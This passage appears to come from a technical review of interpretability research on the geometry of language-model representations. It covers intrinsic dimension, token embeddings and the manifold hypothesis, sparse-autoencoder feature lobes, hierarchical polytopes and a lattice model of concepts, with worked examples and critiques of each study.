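The explanation depends on activations of the same word lying close together, which Osman and colleagues checked directly. In early and middle layers, nearly all of an activation's m − 1 nearest neighbours belonged to the same word. In the final layers, the share fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for the most varied sets, still far above chance. It may fall because the final layers focus on the next token, but Osman and colleagues leave the reason open.

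This matters for any study that collects activations from ordinary text and looks at which ones are closest to each other. The nearest neighbours of an activation for "dog" may all come from other instances of "dog", and their arrangement then shows how context changes one word, not how dogs relate to cats. Schiekiera and colleagues avoided this problem by giving each noun a single vector. It could affect the loops that Gardinazzi and colleagues counted, since prompts may be neighbours only because they end in the same token.

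The finding that intrinsic dimension tends to peak in the middle layers of a network is more robust, as Osman and colleagues found this peak in both regimes. They also found a second, sharper peak in later layers, but only in sets near the transition, where the estimate drifts from one regime to the other. A researcher with just one such set could have mistaken the second peak for a stage of the model's computation.

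### Token embeddings and smooth surfaces

Input embeddings are the vectors that enter the residual stream before the first layer. In *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether the input embeddings of GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B could lie on a smooth manifold. A manifold, in the strict sense, looks like flat space of one fixed dimension around every point.

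One test for a manifold is to count, for each token, how many others lie within distance r and plot the logarithm of the count against the logarithm of r. On a smooth d-dimensional surface, this gives a straight line of slope d, so a significant change of slope is evidence against a manifold. For the token "#" in GPT-2, the slope was about 53.

Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser structure, a fibre bundle, which can look thick up close and thin from farther away, like the rope. Its slope can fall as r grows but cannot rise. The slope would rise at a point on a thread that leads into a solid ball, because the count grows slowly along the thread and then much faster once r reaches the ball.

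The embeddings of GPT-2, Llemma, Mistral and Pythia all failed the manifold test at a significance level of 0.001, and all but Pythia's failed the looser test as well. The irregular tokens in GPT-2 can appear only at the beginning of a word. In Pythia, nearly all were fragments with little meaning of their own. Llemma and Mistral have identical vocabularies but different irregularities, so the choice of tokens alone can't be the cause.

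A failed test doesn't prove that no smooth surface exists. A smooth surface can pass through any finite set of points if it is crumpled enough, and Robinson and colleagues accept that sharp curvature could produce the same result. Separate clumps of tokens could also make the slope rise, because the count would grow quickly whenever the ball reached a new clump.

The result concerns the vocabulary as a whole, so it is compatible with a smooth ring for the days of the week. It also concerns the input embeddings, before attention adds context. Robinson and colleagues prove that irregularities can persist into the output of a generic transformer under certain conditions, and expect less stable answers to prompts that contain irregular tokens. But the theorem doesn't identify which activations in the middle of the network would be irregular, or what concept they would belong to.

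### Parallelograms among words

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for structure among the dictionary directions of sparse autoencoders for Gemma-2-2B. At the smallest scale, they searched for groups of four concepts that form a parallelogram, as "man", "woman", "king" and "queen" supposedly do. They computed the differences between pairs of directions and grouped similar differences. If a relation such as country to capital has its own direction, its pairs should fall into one group.

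Li and colleagues searched for parallelograms among the dictionary directions and found mostly noise. They then examined the model's own activations in an early layer, using known word pairs such as Austria–Vienna and Switzerland–Bern. These didn't form good parallelograms either, partly because the largest component of the differences reflected word length, and "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three words. Removing such irrelevant differences with linear discriminant analysis made the groups tighter and the parallelograms much clearer.

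The clean parallelograms therefore come from processed activations, not from the dictionary. The processing also favours parallelograms, because the method is given the pairs that share a relation and searches for directions in which those pairs agree. With thousands of dimensions and few examples, it could make almost any grouping look tidy. Applying the same projection to new countries and capitals would be a stronger test.

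Two sets of concepts can have matching relations without sharing directions. In *How Relations Impose Embedding-Space Structure*, Cowley, Lau and colleagues (2026) compared words for water, such as "icy water" and "steam", with temperatures in Celsius. They built a contrastive direction for each concept at layer 10 of the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B and took the differences between concepts, which they call moves. Matching moves, such as the one from icy to boiling water and the one from 1 to 100°C, had an average cosine similarity of only 0.07, so the two sets hardly shared a "warmer" direction.

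The two sets were nevertheless arranged similarly. When two water moves were similar, the corresponding temperature moves tended to be similar too, with a rank correlation of 0.62. Randomly reassigning the temperatures gave an average correlation of 0.31, and 95 per cent of reassignments gave less than 0.41. Cowley and colleagues found similar agreement for metaphors such as "argument is war", but for only two of ten comparisons between professions.

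The random baseline is a little too easy to beat for temperature, because both sets run in order from cold to hot, and any two sets of concepts arranged along smooth curves might agree to some extent. Comparing water with an unrelated ordered scale, such as years, would show whether the agreement reflects a link between these two domains or a general tendency to arrange ordered things in a line. The same objection applies to the metaphor "importance is size", which pairs two ordered scales, but less to "argument is war", since "attack" and "defend" have no such order. The study doesn't test whether the model uses any of these shared arrangements.

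### Lobes in a feature dictionary

At a larger scale, Li and colleagues tested whether dictionary features that are active in the same texts also have similar directions. They ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which of about 16,000 features at layer 12 were active in each block of 256 tokens. The best measure of joint activity was the phi coefficient,

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(m₁•m₀•m•₁m•₀)

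where m₁₁ is the number of blocks with both features, m₀₀ the number with neither, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers with only one. The terms under the root are the totals with and without each feature. If two features each occur in 20 of 100 blocks and share 15, φ is 0.69. If they share only the 4 expected by chance, it is 0.

Li and colleagues grouped the features by this coefficient alone, without using their directions. With two groups, one corresponded roughly to code and mathematics and the other to English prose. With three, the prose split into short messages and dialogue in one group and longer scientific texts in another. Li and colleagues call these groups lobes, after the regions of the brain.

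Two tests examined whether a lobe also occupies its own part of the space. One compared the lobes with groups based on cosine similarity, and the agreement was 954 standard deviations above what shuffled labels gave. The other trained a classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction, and its accuracy was 74 standard deviations above that for random directions.

These huge numbers are only weak evidence that the lobes are sharply separated. With 16,000 features, even a slight tendency for related features to point the same way would be many standard deviations from chance. The null hypothesis is also that activity and direction are unrelated, which few researchers would have expected after seeing neighbour lists such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge.

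At the largest scale, the directions spread more widely along some axes than others. The variance along the i-th widest axis falls roughly as a power of i, with an exponent of −0.47 at layer 12 and −0.24 at layer 0. The hundredth axis therefore has about a ninth of the widest axis's variance at layer 12, and about a third at layer 0. Li and colleagues suggest that middle layers compress information into fewer directions. Their account of clustering by layer is harder to interpret, because they define "clustering entropy" so that higher values mean more clustering and report lower values in the middle layers, yet describe those layers as particularly clustered.

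Later criticism suggests that the dictionary may not be the right object to study. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) cites work finding that autoencoder features often lack the expected causal effects and are of limited use for probing. It also mentions feature splitting, where a larger dictionary divides one feature into several, and absorption, where a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover. Both would change the points whose geometry Li and colleagues measured. A different dictionary would probably still show the broad division between code and prose, but the exact shapes and exponents might change.

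### Categories as polytopes

Concepts also form hierarchies. For example, every eagle is a bird, and every bird is an animal. Kiho Park and colleagues proposed a geometric account of this in a 2024 workshop paper on interpretability. As *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) summarises it, a property such as "is an animal" corresponds to a vector with a definite length as well as a direction. A category with several members corresponds to a polytope, a flat-sided shape whose corners are the members' vectors. Typically it is a simplex, which is a triangle for three members and a tetrahedron for four. These polytopes are unrelated to the ones on which a network computes a linear function.

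In this account, a narrower concept is the broader one plus an offset at right angles to it:

v_animal · (v_bird − v_animal) = 0

If "animal" is (2, 0), then "bird" could be (2, 1) and "mammal" (2, −1). Moving from "bird" to "mammal" changes only the second coordinate, because the first represents "animal". This is an attractive way to encode a hierarchy because a model can change the kind of animal without weakening the representation of "animal" itself.

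These vectors come from the unembedding, so they belong to the output vocabulary, not to the residual stream. Park and colleagues relate the two spaces through a specially chosen inner product, but a right angle between two output vectors doesn't by itself imply one between activations at layer 16. The method also covers only concepts that single output tokens can express. A forum post, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, points out that this excludes truthfulness and sycophancy, among others.

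The post's main objection is more damaging. It reports that the same right angles and polytopes appear practically everywhere, including among words that form no category. A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that word vectors all have length 1 and stand at right angles to one another, which is roughly true of random vectors in thousands of dimensions. Let a category's vector be the average of its N members, and a subcategory's the average of n of them. Each member's product with itself is 1 and with any other is 0, so

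v_category · v_subcategory = 1/N and v_category · v_category = 1/N

The two are equal, so the offset between subcategory and category is exactly perpendicular to the category. This holds for birds among animals, but also for the group "eagle" and "Tuesday" within the group "eagle", "Tuesday", "invoice" and "blue". Park and colleagues estimate their vectors with a more elaborate method than averaging, but the example shows that a right angle alone isn't evidence of a hierarchy.

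The simplex is even easier to obtain. Any four points that don't lie in one plane form a tetrahedron, and four arbitrary words in a space of thousands of dimensions almost never lie in one plane. A more informative result would be a component that all animal words share, including words left out when the vector was estimated, and that other words lack.

A simplex could reflect the training task as much as any relation between meanings. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* cites research on neural collapse, the tendency of trained classifiers to place the averages of their classes at the corners of a simplex. Other researchers have extended this work to next-token prediction.

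The hierarchy may come from patterns in text. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) uses how often words appear near one another to predict that successive principal components split a hierarchy of concepts from coarse groups to fine ones. Suppose that "eagle", "robin", "dog" and "cat" each have a similarity of 1 with themselves, 0.6 with the other animal in their class, and 0.2 with each animal in the other class. After we subtract the average, the leading component separates birds from mammals, with a variance of 1.2 in these units, even though we assumed no special direction for "bird". The next two components separate eagle from robin and dog from cat, with a variance of 0.4 each.

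The paper confirms this pattern in word2vec embeddings for parts of WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning, and finds that it extends well to language models. It concludes that the hierarchical geometry is real but needn't come from exactly perpendicular concept directions. This partly answers the objection, because arbitrary words wouldn't split from coarse to fine along a known hierarchy.

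### Concepts as intersections of half-spaces

*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) defines concepts by their attributes instead of their members. Each attribute, such as "can fly", has a direction d and a threshold τ, and an activation v has the attribute if v·d ≥ τ. The activations that satisfy this form a half-space, the region on one side of a flat surface. A concept is the region where several half-spaces overlap. Birds of prey, for example, lie where "can fly" and "hunts" overlap.

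Adding an attribute to a concept can only shrink its region, so more specific concepts lie inside more general ones. The regions are also convex, as Gärdenfors proposed for natural concepts. A ring isn't convex, and Xiong acknowledges that cyclic concepts such as months may not fit.

Under this definition, concepts form a lattice, meaning that any two concepts have a most specific concept that includes both and a most general one that both include. Suppose an eagle flies and hunts, a dove only flies and a wolf only hunts. The flying animals are the eagle and the dove, and the hunting animals are the eagle and the wolf, so the most general concept that both include contains only the eagle. Xiong proves that thresholds on attribute directions always produce a lattice, but notes that this is a standard result once the table of objects and attributes is fixed. It would hold even for a table filled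 in at random, so the evidence has to come from whether the model's activations give the right table and the right inclusions.

The data cover five domains of WordNet, ranging in size from 1,009 events to 7,704 plants. GPT-4o proposed between 60 and 184 attributes per domain and labelled every object. Xiong represented each object by its last-layer activations, averaged over tokens and synonyms, so these results concern the residual stream, unlike those on polytopes, but only at its end. Xiong found the directions with linear discriminant analysis and set each threshold at the midpoint between the averages for objects with and without the attribute, which makes each attribute boundary the boundary of a linear probe.

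To test whether concept A falls under concept B, Xiong scored both on every attribute and calculated

Inclusion(A in B) = Σ φ(bₘ) σ(aₘ) / Σ φ(bₘ)

where aₘ and bₘ are the scores on attribute m, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and φ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ). The idea is that A should have the attributes that are strong in B. If "eagle" scores 0.7 on both flying and hunting, and "bird" scores 0.95 on flying and −0.3 on hunting, then the inclusion of eagle in bird is 0.67 and that of bird in eagle is 0.57, which is the right order.

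The table shows F1 scores for Llama 3.1 8B. The baseline uses simple averages instead of the fitted directions.

| Domain | Attributes, fitted | Attributes, baseline | Inclusion, fitted | Inclusion, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 82.5 | 63.7 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Plants | 82.4 | 63.3 | 70.4 | 63.8 |
| Food | 80.1 | 68.1 | 75.4 | 55.7 |
| Events | 71.5 | 63.9 | 68.3 | 59.1 |
| Cognition | 75.0 | 68.4 | 69.6 | 56.8 |

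Random directions scored about 45 to 50 on attributes, so the activations contain a good deal of information about attributes. The inclusion scores are lower but still above the baseline in this model. Xiong says the fitted directions consistently outperform the baselines, but for plants in Mistral 7B the baseline scored higher on inclusion, 60.5 to 57.1.

The inclusion formula is also less selective than the small example suggests. Xiong scales each concept's scores to a length of 1, so with 100 attributes a typical score is about 0.1 or −0.1. The weight φ then differs little between an attribute that B has (0.74) and one that it lacks (0.64), and most inclusion values will be close to 0.5 whatever the concepts are.

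The good scores may come as much from the labels as from the lattice. GPT-4o can identify which animals are birds, so its attribute table probably already implies much of the WordNet hierarchy. If it does, any activations from which a probe can recover the table would give reasonable inclusions. Comparing the scores with those from GPT-4o's table alone would show what the geometry adds.

Xiong also tested whether the model's geometry supports combining concepts. Generalising "dog" and "wolf" produced "predator", "animal" and "canine", which is sensible. Their intersection should contain whatever is both a dog and a wolf, but the top results were "dog", "hound", "puppy" and "terrier". The top results for the intersection of "horse" and "zebra" included "pony" and "stallion". These look more like neighbours of "dog" and "horse" than intersections.

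The formula for intersections may be part of the problem. Xiong defines the intersection of two concepts as having every attribute that either concept has, so its score on each attribute should be the larger of the two concepts' scores. The formula takes the smaller score, which keeps only the attributes the concepts share and so describes their generalisation.
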